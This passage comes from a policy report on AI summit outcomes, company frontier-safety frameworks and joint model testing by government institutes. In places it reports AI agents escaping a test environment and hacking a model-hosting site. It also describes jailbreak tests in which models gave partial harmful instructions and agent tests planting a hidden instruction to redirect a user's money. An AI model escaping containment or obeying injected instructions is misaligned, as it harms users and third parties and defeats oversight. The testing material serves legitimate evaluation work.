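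A company that hired its own outside testers, with a ministry's approval, would satisfy the second and third versions but not the first. None of the three specifies which models to test, how long before release to test them, or what happens if the testers find something dangerous.

In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not yet given the British institute access to their models before release. This is some evidence against the summit's effectiveness, because the promise alone had changed little in five months. Yet Politico could write the story only because the companies had made a public promise that a journalist could check, and bad publicity is one of the few penalties for breaking a voluntary promise.

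In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. By May 2026 the institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, counted more than 40 evaluations. Practice did change, since no government routinely tested commercial AI models before 2023 and at least two did three years later. The number of evaluations alone doesn't show how many took place before release, how long the testers had, or whether any developer changed a model because of the results.

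It is much less clear that the summit caused this, because some of the measures announced at Bletchley repeated earlier ones, with more signatories. In June 2023, five months before Bletchley, Sunak had announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models. Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests to the American government.

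Governments have a national security reason to test AI models whether or not they hold summits, because a model might be able to break into computer networks or help someone make a pathogen. If summit diplomacy had been sustaining the tests, they should have faded in 2025, when the summits turned to investment and the United States stopped signing their declarations. If security was the motive, testing should have continued with a narrower focus on weapons and hacking.

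The second prediction was more accurate. Within days of the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name that June, and the institute continued testing. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for anyone who was not an American national. No summit declaration has changed a company's release decisions nearly as quickly. According to the blog post *Tug-of-War*, the restriction lasted about 18 days. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* reported massive disruption for foreign companies and governments that relied on the models.

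Bletchley still probably deserves some credit. It put ten countries, the EU and most of the leading developers behind the same idea, and it sped up the creation of the institutes that would do the testing. If security agencies would have obtained the same access by August 2025 anyway, and the summit brought the first American agreements forward by a year, its contribution would be the tests done in that year and whatever the testers learned by starting early. That could be valuable, because methods take time to develop, but it would be a much smaller contribution than all 40 evaluations. The documents don't show whether the summit brought the agreements forward by a year, a month or not at all.

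### Rival meetings in 2026

After the New Delhi summit, governments did much of their work on advanced AI outside the summit series, with the United States and China mostly working in separate forums. At the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026, Semafor found a massive Chinese delegation but no Trump administration officials and no leaders of the American frontier labs. The Chinese delegates told ministers from developing countries that free Chinese models were the future for most of the world. A week later, at a conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping called on countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source.

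That month China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which works on governance standards and training, with 29 founding members. The American-led alternative, Pax Silica, had 24 members and deals with supply chains for chips and minerals, so the two aren't exact counterparts. Kazakhstan was the only country in both, according to *Tug-of-War*. The summer's events broadly fit the title of a Brookings briefing for an unofficial dialogue that month, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

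The United States and China agreed on one thing, an "incident line" for AI emergencies, which came out of private talks when Trump and Xi met in Washington in September. Before the meeting, the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quoted David Sacks, a senior adviser to Trump, on why a pact to slow AI development would fail: "we don't have trust and we can't verify". An opinion piece in The Brussels Times, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, judged that the meeting had otherwise delivered little and that neither side meant to slow down. By November, Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) was advertising a discussion of how the two countries were moving forward with the emergency channel and a formal dialogue.

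An emergency line is roughly what one would expect two distrustful rivals to accept. Neither has to restrict its own activities or let inspectors in, and both benefit if a call gets through during a crisis. The line does not guarantee that anyone will answer truthfully.

#### The September call

Three days before Trump and Xi met, another group of leaders published a joint statement at the United Nations, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. It also asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The statement is not binding and does not specify the capability thresholds at which such an institution would act (Hindustan Times, *World leaders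 call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission as signatories. The list on the Finnish president's site has 22 names but only 20 countries, because one name is the Commission's president and Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice or included a country that joined a day later. More importantly, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories.

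The leaders who signed were reacting more to recent events than to the summits. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents. In September, a former Anthropic researcher warned publicly that AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and several chief executives called for slower development. The summits had been running for almost three years by then, so the incidents better explain the timing.

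The September text also suggests that Bletchley did not settle the question of testing. Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and the EU had taken part in the Bletchley session on testing before release, and in 2026 their leaders were asking companies for such tests again. Perhaps they wanted to turn a practice that covers some models at some companies into a rule for all of them. That would be progress, but it would also mean that the original promise was still only partly fulfilled.

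#### Britain and Canada

Agreements between two governments attract less attention and can be more specific. In October 2026 the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced regular exchanges between the British and Canadian institutes on new capabilities, emerging risks and testing methods. Sensitive reports would go through Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that links the two countries with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The governments also made a very weak commitment to "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

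The partnership renews one that the two countries first announced in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, which suggests the summit encouraged it. But Britain and Canada had shared secrets for decades, and the use of intelligence channels suggests they would have found a way to discuss dangerous AI models without the summit. The summit's contribution may have been to bring two civilian institutes into a relationship previously limited to intelligence agencies and militaries.

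#### One text from Paris, two titles

On 9 November 2026 President Macron hosted a meeting on AI safety in Paris, with about 50 participants, many of them by video. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) are the same agreement from that meeting, with matching wording under different titles.

The lists of signatories don't match. The Dutch government names nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists ten companies, the nine on the Dutch list plus Sakana AI.

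The Dutch list most likely counts leaders who attended as signatories. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports the French presidency's list of leaders who took part, which is identical to the Dutch list of signatories once France is added. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) says Prime Minister Andy Burnham joined a call and does not mention a signature. This omission is weak evidence, since the British released their account about two hours before the French published the text. Six countries is the safer count, but it isn't certain.

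If six is right, five of those governments had already signed the September call, and France was the only new one. The main addition was the ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They made a fairly specific promise to build ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use. Their promise on outside testing is much weaker. They will support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a manner "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company can keep that promise without changing anything, which makes it the kind of shallow commitment that Downs and colleagues warned about.

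The French safety group CeSIA said that the text lacked teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. The signatories did agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This promise should be easy to check, because outsiders will be able to see whether the repository exists and, if it does, who contributes to it.

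### Large summits and small meetings

The strongest claim that the summits changed practice comes from Velasco and colleagues, who write that the summits empowered safety teams inside AI companies. Their memo offers no evidence for this. Two of the thirty authors worked at Google DeepMind, so they may well have seen such an effect firsthand, but they also had some interest in reporting it.

The claim could still be true. A head of safety who wants more staff can point out that the chief executive will soon be explaining the company's framework on stage with ministers. Researchers could look for this effect in existing company records, such as the size of safety teams before and after Seoul, or the dates when managers approved new tests. An increase only at the companies that signed would suggest that the claim is true but wouldn't prove it.

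Chatham House is more critical of big summits. In a comment published during the New Delhi meeting, where Indian officials expected a quarter of a million visitors and the agenda had seven broad themes, it argues that such a crowded event has too many aims to produce a meaningful agreement. It says experts and regional groups should work out solutions in smaller settings, then bring them to large gatherings for wider support. It also accepts that an imperfect summit is better than none.

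The two positions differ less than they appear to. Chatham House asks whether summits produce international agreements, while Velasco and colleagues mostly ask whether summits push companies and governments to act. Velasco and colleagues also want a smaller core group, and propose one track for the governance of advanced AI, limited to the leading AI countries and companies, and a second, more open track for public benefits.

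The record offers some evidence that small meetings work better. Bletchley had roughly 150 representatives, and its most consequential promise came from a session with only ten countries, the EU and the companies. The far larger New Delhi summit produced no concrete commitments. But the two summits' hosts also had different aims, and the American government had gone from supporting safety commitments to distrusting them, so a meeting of 150 people in February 2026 might not have done any better.

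The November meeting in Paris is a useful test of the argument because it was small, dealt only with safety, and included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. It still ended with a promise of outside testing that companies could keep without changing their practices. Small expert bodies can also depend on summits. Chatham House's example of a good one, the International AI Safety Report, exists because governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit.

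Which countries take part seems to matter at least as much as how many do. Most frontier developers are based in the United States and China, and neither country signed the September call or the November text. Britain is now trying the G20, a group of large economies that includes both countries, and takes over its presidency in 2027. In the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" built on four principles: that humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers report risks and incidents, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that AI serves the public good.

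The plan will be difficult to carry out because the G20 works by consensus, and *Rise to this moment* (Stan, 2026) describes Britain's aim as global AI rules that Trump rejects. A text that both the United States and China can accept may be as vague as the New Delhi declaration. Burnham has also opened the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute to other countries, and governments without their own testers may find that more useful than another set of principles.

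Burnham has also said that the institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If those standards specify particular tests and a date by which developers should run them, researchers could record what each company does beforehand and compare it with what it does afterwards. The earlier summit texts on testing were not precise enough to allow this comparison.

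## Audits of the promises companies made in Seoul

The Seoul commitments are the clearest test so far of whether a summit can change what AI companies do, because they had named signatories, a deadline and a result that outsiders can check. Twelve of the twenty signatories have published the safety framework they promised, half of them in the month of the deadline. But most of the frameworks are vague, and several companies have since weakened theirs.

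### What the signatories promised

In the commitments the UK government published in May 2024, each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "intolerable" unless reduced. A company might decide, for instance, that a model crosses a threshold if it can help someone with a basic science degree make a known biological weapon. Its framework would describe how it tests for that ability and which safeguards a model must have before release, such as filters that block dangerous questions. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could bring the risk below the threshold. The companies also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold, and promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025.

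The Seoul promises let a company revise its approach if it explains the change publicly. They also cover only frontier models, defined as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that has fallen behind can argue that the promises don't apply to it.

The signatories also affirmed a list of good practices, such as attacking their own models to find flaws, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and labelling AI-generated images. This list closely follows eight promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. The thresholds, the promise to stop and the published framework were new in Seoul, so they matter most in judging the summit's effect.

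### Who published a framework, and when

| First safety framework | Signatories |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic |
| December 2023 | OpenAI |
| May 2024, just before the Seoul summit | Google DeepMind |
| Later in 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| February 2025, the month of the Paris summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (a draft, with a final version in August) |
| By March 2025 | NVIDIA |
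| Only a related document | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) |
| None | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps the standard count of published frameworks. The December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with frameworks, the same twelve as the March edition. An older version of METR's tracker, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes xAI's draft but nothing from NVIDIA, so NVIDIA probably published shortly after the deadline.

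Eight companies published a first framework in the nine months between the two summits, and six of them did so in the last month, February 2025. If publications had been spread evenly, only about one would have fallen in that month. The deadline almost certainly affected when companies published.

It is harder to tell whether the Seoul summit affected which companies published frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before the summit, so it can account for at most nine of the twelve, or ten if Google DeepMind wrote its framework in anticipation. Some of the nine may have had other reasons. For example, the EU was drafting its code of practice for AI developers in the same months, and a company that expected to need a framework under the code lost little by finishing it in time for the Paris summit.

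But if law had been the main reason, more signatories should have published when the EU completed its code in July 2025, or when California's law took effect in January 2026. None seems to have done so. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, still counted twelve companies with frameworks in March 2026. Some of the companies without one may be too small for the laws to cover, which weakens this argument a little. Still, several of the nine frameworks probably would not have existed in early 2025 without the summit.

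A comparison with companies that did not sign supports the same conclusion. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, and neither has published a framework, though self-selection probably exaggerates the contrast.

Publishing something by the deadline was also easier than meeting the full promise. Ten of the sixteen original signatories had published by the end of February 2025, if xAI's draft counts. But the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the sixteen had not met the promise in full (*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). The companies it named as falling short included Meta and xAI, which had published, and Mistral, which had not. None of them faced a penalty beyond bad publicity.

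### The Chinese signatories

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that none of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI) has published a framework. The Seoul commitments have therefore produced no framework in China, the country with the most frontier developers after the United States. Five of the other seventeen signatories also lack one.

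Chinese companies had less need of a voluntary safety framework at home. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to register public-facing generative AI models that could influence public opinion, and to pass a security assessment before release. But these assessments deal mostly with political content, discrimination and reliability, and very little with catastrophic risk.

China has its own voluntary promises. In December 2024 seventeen companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. An update in July 2025 added a promise to assess misuse in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. The passages that Zhang and colleagues quote contain no danger thresholds and no promise to stop. The closest Chinese counterpart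 to a Western framework comes from the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI. It sets "yellow lines" that call for stronger protection and "red lines" that can halt development or release, but they wrote it as an example for developers to adopt.

Little of the resulting work is public. Concordia AI found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can hack computers or copy themselves, but it has not released the results. A count of published frameworks will therefore miss some Chinese safety testing, and nobody outside the companies knows how much.

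### What the frameworks contain

Of the twelve frameworks in METR's December 2025 review, nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only the frameworks from Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI do all three. By this measure, six of the twenty signatories had frameworks that covered the core of what they promised in Seoul.

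A framework can include an element but describe it too vaguely to be usable. The most detailed audit of the wording comes from SaferAI, an AI safety organisation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria form four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Scores on each criterion range from 0 percent if the framework ignores it to 100 percent if the framework is exemplary, and "we will" earns more than "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked that it was consistent between companies.

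Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent, xAI 16, and Cohere 8, the lowest score. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. For example, if one company scored 90 and 0 on two equally important criteria and another scored 0 and 90, each would average 45, but a company that copied the better provision on each criterion would score 90.

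| Part of the framework | Median company | Company copying every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A typical company could therefore triple its score without inventing anything. The gap is widest in governance, where the methods are well established. Banks and nuclear companies have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. G42, an Emirati company, scored 90 percent for its committee of managers responsible for AI risk, while ten of the other companies scored 10 percent or less. The best existing practices score lowest in risk analysis, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods.

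The frameworks are public, so any company can already read its rivals' best provisions. Ignorance is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, and the gap is not a strong argument for more meetings at which companies learn from one another. Companies outside the leading five hold the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, or that it is easier for a company to promise a lot when its models are too weak to trigger the promise.

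The criteria go well beyond what companies promised in Seoul, so a score of 18 percent does not mean that a company kept 18 percent of its promise. Some of the findings do bear directly on the promise. xAI defines the harm it wants to avoid as more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither gives the probability of such an event that it would accept. No company sets a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent. No framework scored above 50 percent on halting development, and eight scored 25 percent or less. The signatories agreed in Seoul that it should be possible to tell when a model has breached a threshold, and vague thresholds fall short of that.

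The exact ranking is less reliable than these findings. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, but Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. AI Lab Watch counted safety research and other conduct, while SaferAI judged only the wording of the frameworks.

### The earlier promises to the White House

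An audit of the 2023 White House commitments used a different method and produced much higher scores. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They looked for public evidence that each of the sixteen companies had done these things by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

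The two audits used different standards, so their averages do not show that companies kept their White House promises better than their Seoul ones. Wang and colleagues gave full credit for any sufficient public evidence of an action, while Stelling and colleagues judged the detail of a written policy against the standards of much older industries. The White House audit probably understates what companies do in some areas, such as protecting model weights. The average score there was only 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero, but companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret. Some of the eleven also do little model development, so the promise hardly applied to them.

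The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, each at least 60 percent. Membership may not be the cause, because large developers with established safety teams were more ready to join and better able to document their work. Companies that signed earlier also scored higher, perhaps partly because they had more time. Apple signed in July 2024, only five months before the audit's cut-off.

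Wang and colleagues could not tell what the companies would have done without the commitments. They recommend that future signatories report after six months on what they did for each promise and what they changed because of it. Companies would have an incentive to exaggerate, but a dated list of changes would be far easier to check than a general claim of responsibility.

### Publishing a policy and following it

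A company's safety practices can be better or worse than its published framework suggests. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) note in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that even a company's board and many of its employees may not know whether it follows its own framework. They propose that outside reviewers interview staff and inspect internal records. Only Anthropic and G42 had committed to such reviews when the paper was written. Anthropic limited its reviews to whether it had followed its procedures, so a reviewer could find it compliant without judging whether its safeguards worked.

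In July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document describing a model's abilities and test results), although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's hacking abilities exceeded thresholds in the February draft of the framework, and that xAI left those thresholds out of the final version, published in August.

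Anthropic provides the best-documented case of a framework changing practice. In May 2025 it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached its threshold for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, so it released the model with stronger protection against theft and jailbreaks. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that the need to comply with its framework had led it to develop better filters for content about such weapons. This is the company's own account, but the filters exist and the order of events fits. However, Anthropic had written its framework eight months before Seoul, so the case is weak evidence that the summit changed practice. Nobody has documented a similar case at one of the nine companies whose first framework came after the summit.

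### Promises that changed

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the audit, so Stelling and colleagues could compare versions. In February 2025 xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately". By August it had dropped the testing commitment and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three internal councils to oversee its decisions, and the revised one replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". The revision also removed a numerical example, a model that could double the pace of AI progress, from one of the thresholds.

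Some of these changes may have fixed badly designed promises. But the companies that signed in Seoul had promised to explain publicly why they revised their approach, and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes.

Google DeepMind's revision also let the company consider how much risk a model would add beyond what competitors' models already posed. Meta and OpenAI have comparable provisions. Such clauses make sense for a single company, since holding back a model achieves little if a rival has already released an equally dangerous one. But when many companies have them, standards can fall across the industry without any company breaking a promise.

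#### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the best-known commitment from its safety policy. It had described the policy as a promise not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves the most demanding measures into the second category. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of these measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

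The main reason Anthropic gave was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It also said that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act and that no single company could protect model weights from the most capable states.

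Chris Painter, METR's policy director, said the change showed that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing risk were not keeping pace with AI, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. Painter also worried that without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually without reaching a point where anyone had to stop.

Williams and Freund were more sympathetic, though they call their initial reaction rather negative. They point out that the old promise had an escape clause. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any rival nearing a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold,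 since doing so could trigger a costly pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on the risks of its models, including some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund would rather the company be honest about its limits than make a promise it would not keep.

That is a fair defence of the new policy, but it also means the old one gave outsiders a false sense of security for more than two years, because Anthropic had let many people believe the pause commitment was binding. Williams and Freund also note that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should press harder for regulation than it has.

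They feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several of the index's seven reviewers share that concern. The timing does not show that Anthropic's decision influenced the others, and Google DeepMind's clause about competitors came before that decision.

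The retreat partly fits the theory that companies weaken their promises when competition grows. According to the theory, companies that have fallen behind should retreat first, but leading developers were among those that retreated. Anthropic also promised to follow some of its stricter recommendations if it can be confident that relevant rivals are doing the same. A developer in an assurance game would make that kind of offer, and coordination could still help if someone can verify what rivals do.

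The change is hard to reconcile with the promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot keep below its thresholds. Anthropic did explain its reasons publicly, as the signatories had agreed to do, so it can argue that it followed the procedure, even though it abandoned much of the substance. Yet it withheld its Mythos model from the public only two months after dropping the pledge. Written pledges are therefore an unreliable guide to behaviour, since a company may abandon a pledge or hold back a dangerous model without having made one.

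### When law took over

Since 2025 some companies have needed a framework whether or not they signed anything in Seoul.

| Rule | Timing | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025 | A way to show compliance with binding EU law; risk levels must be measurable |
| California's SB 53 | In force January 2026 | Large developers must publish a framework and follow it; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
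| New York's RAISE Act | In force January 2027 | Similar duties; fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois act | Yearly audits from 2028 | Independent auditors |

The EU code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must prove in some other way that it complies with the law. The code requires measurable risk levels, which goes further than most of the Seoul frameworks, where danger is described in terms such as "meaningful uplift". The main weakness of the Seoul commitments was that nobody could penalise a company for breaking them. California law addresses this by allowing fines for companies that break their own published frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

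But California's law lets each developer choose much of what its framework says, and Anthropic was free to drop its pause commitment eight weeks after the law took effect. Fining companies for breaking promises can also encourage them to promise less. No company has cited fines as a reason for weakening its framework, and Anthropic deals with its legal duties in a separate document, but an auditor who sees vaguer language after 2025 should consider whether fines contributed to it.

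Supporters of voluntary commitments reply that the frameworks gave legislators something to write into law. Anthropic claims that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within a few months, and that the principles behind these policies informed laws in California, New York and the EU. Google DeepMind took eight months, but the wider claim is credible. Williams and Freund also describe the company frameworks as a foundation for these laws. California's SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to explain how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published a framework with this structure in 2023, and the signatories endorsed the structure in Seoul.

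Legislators may not have needed the summit. Three companies had published frameworks before it, and in February 2024 a California senator had introduced an earlier bill that would have required written safety protocols, though the governor later vetoed it. Lawmakers would probably have had a model to copy without the summit. The summit spread the practice to as many as nine more companies, which made it harder for the industry to argue that publishing a framework was impractical. If that argument would otherwise have delayed or weakened the laws, the most valuable effect of the Seoul commitments may have been on legislators rather than on the companies that signed them.

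## Joint tests by government institutes

A company's safety threshold is of little use if two evaluators can test the same model and disagree about whether it exceeds the threshold. The government institutes in the Network have tried to reduce such disagreements by testing models together. Their three published joint exercises exposed errors in the institutes' own methods and led them to run later tests differently. There is no public evidence that the exercises led a developer to change a model or delay a release.

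The Network launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, plus the European Union's AI Office. Three of them had completed a pilot exercise before the launch.

### One arithmetic test, three scores

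In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). One test was GSM8K, a public set of school-level arithmetic word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Yet Singapore recorded 89.9 percent, Britain 94.8 percent and the United States 96.4 percent.

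The teams then shared their code, read through the model's answers together and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and the teams had set different limits on the length of an answer. If the model ends its reasoning with "$1,250" and the scoring program accepts only "1250", the program marks a correct answer wrong. A tight length limit also lowers the score if it cuts the model off before it reaches a correct answer. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent, almost the same as the American score.

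Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1 to 3.8 percent, so the test itself accounted for about three-fifths of the mistakes first attributed to the model. The original score of 89.9 percent looks plausible, and an institute working alone might have had no reason to question it.

Singapore might have caught the error without the Network by comparing its score with one the developer had published, a check the Network now recommends. But that comparison would only have shown that the scores differed. To find out why, the institutes needed one another's code and logs, and a developer may not be willing to share its own. A secret test or an unreleased model may also have no published score to compare with.

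The institutes also used SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. The score measures how closely the model's answer matches the correct one.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United States | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

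These differences came mostly from deliberate choices. The American team spent extra time improving its instructions, so its score is closer to the best the model can do, while the British score is closer to what a user would get from a simple request. Both measurements are useful, but they could lead to opposite decisions. If this had been a test of a dangerous skill, and a company had promised extra safeguards at a score of 80, only the American result would have required them.

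A joint test can reveal that kind of ambiguity in a threshold, but only the company or a regulator can remove it. The institutes responded by reporting the range of scores under different approaches. They also suggested that, before testing, teams write down their plans and agree on how to report negative results.

The institutes chose easy tests because their aim was to practise working together. The Network acknowledged that the arithmetic and reading tests were probably saturated, meaning that the best models all score too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish them.

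### Ten languages

The next exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore and Japan led it, and the Network published the results at the Paris summit in February 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The institutes started with 699 English prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. They translated these into nine other languages, including French, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran all of them on two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third AI model graded the responses, and speakers of each language at the institutes checked its grades.

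Safeguards were slightly weaker in most other languages than in English, usually by no more than 10 to 15 percent. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In five languages, including Mandarin and Kiswahili, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions.

The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5 percent of the time in six of the ten languages, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). The rate was highest in Japanese (18.9 percent) and Telugu (15.0 percent). AI companies have plenty of Japanese text to train on, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

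The Network's membership helped this exercise more obviously than it helped the pilot. A single institute could have hired translators, but for each language it would have needed people who also understood the test. Most languages still had few reviewers, and some reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

Britain led a separate set of hacking tests on Mistral Large, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The model attempted 40 tasks from Cybench, a public benchmark, ten times each in English and ten times each in Korean, for 800 attempts. It also answered 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark ten times each. The problems in the pilot led the institutes to make a small but well-documented change in practice, which was to agree on their prompts and software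 before these tests began. They reported that this saved time when they reviewed the results.

Using one set-up can hide errors, however. The pilot exposed Singapore's error because three teams did the same work separately. If all three had used the same faulty scoring program, they might all have reported about 90 percent and taken their agreement as confirmation. In the language exercise, Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems, which gave some protection. But they copied Singapore's settings, so they would probably have repeated any mistake in them.

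### Agents and AI judges

The July 2025 exercise tested agents, AI systems that plan a task and carry it out with tools such as email or a web browser. Nine of the Network's ten members took part, all but the United States. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, the exercise was the Network's largest so far, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking.

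Most of the 1,500 tasks were translations. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes datasets containing 158 different tasks. Some asked the agent to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file in which an attacker had hidden an instruction to send the user's money to someone else. The tools only simulated these actions, so no real money or data was at risk.

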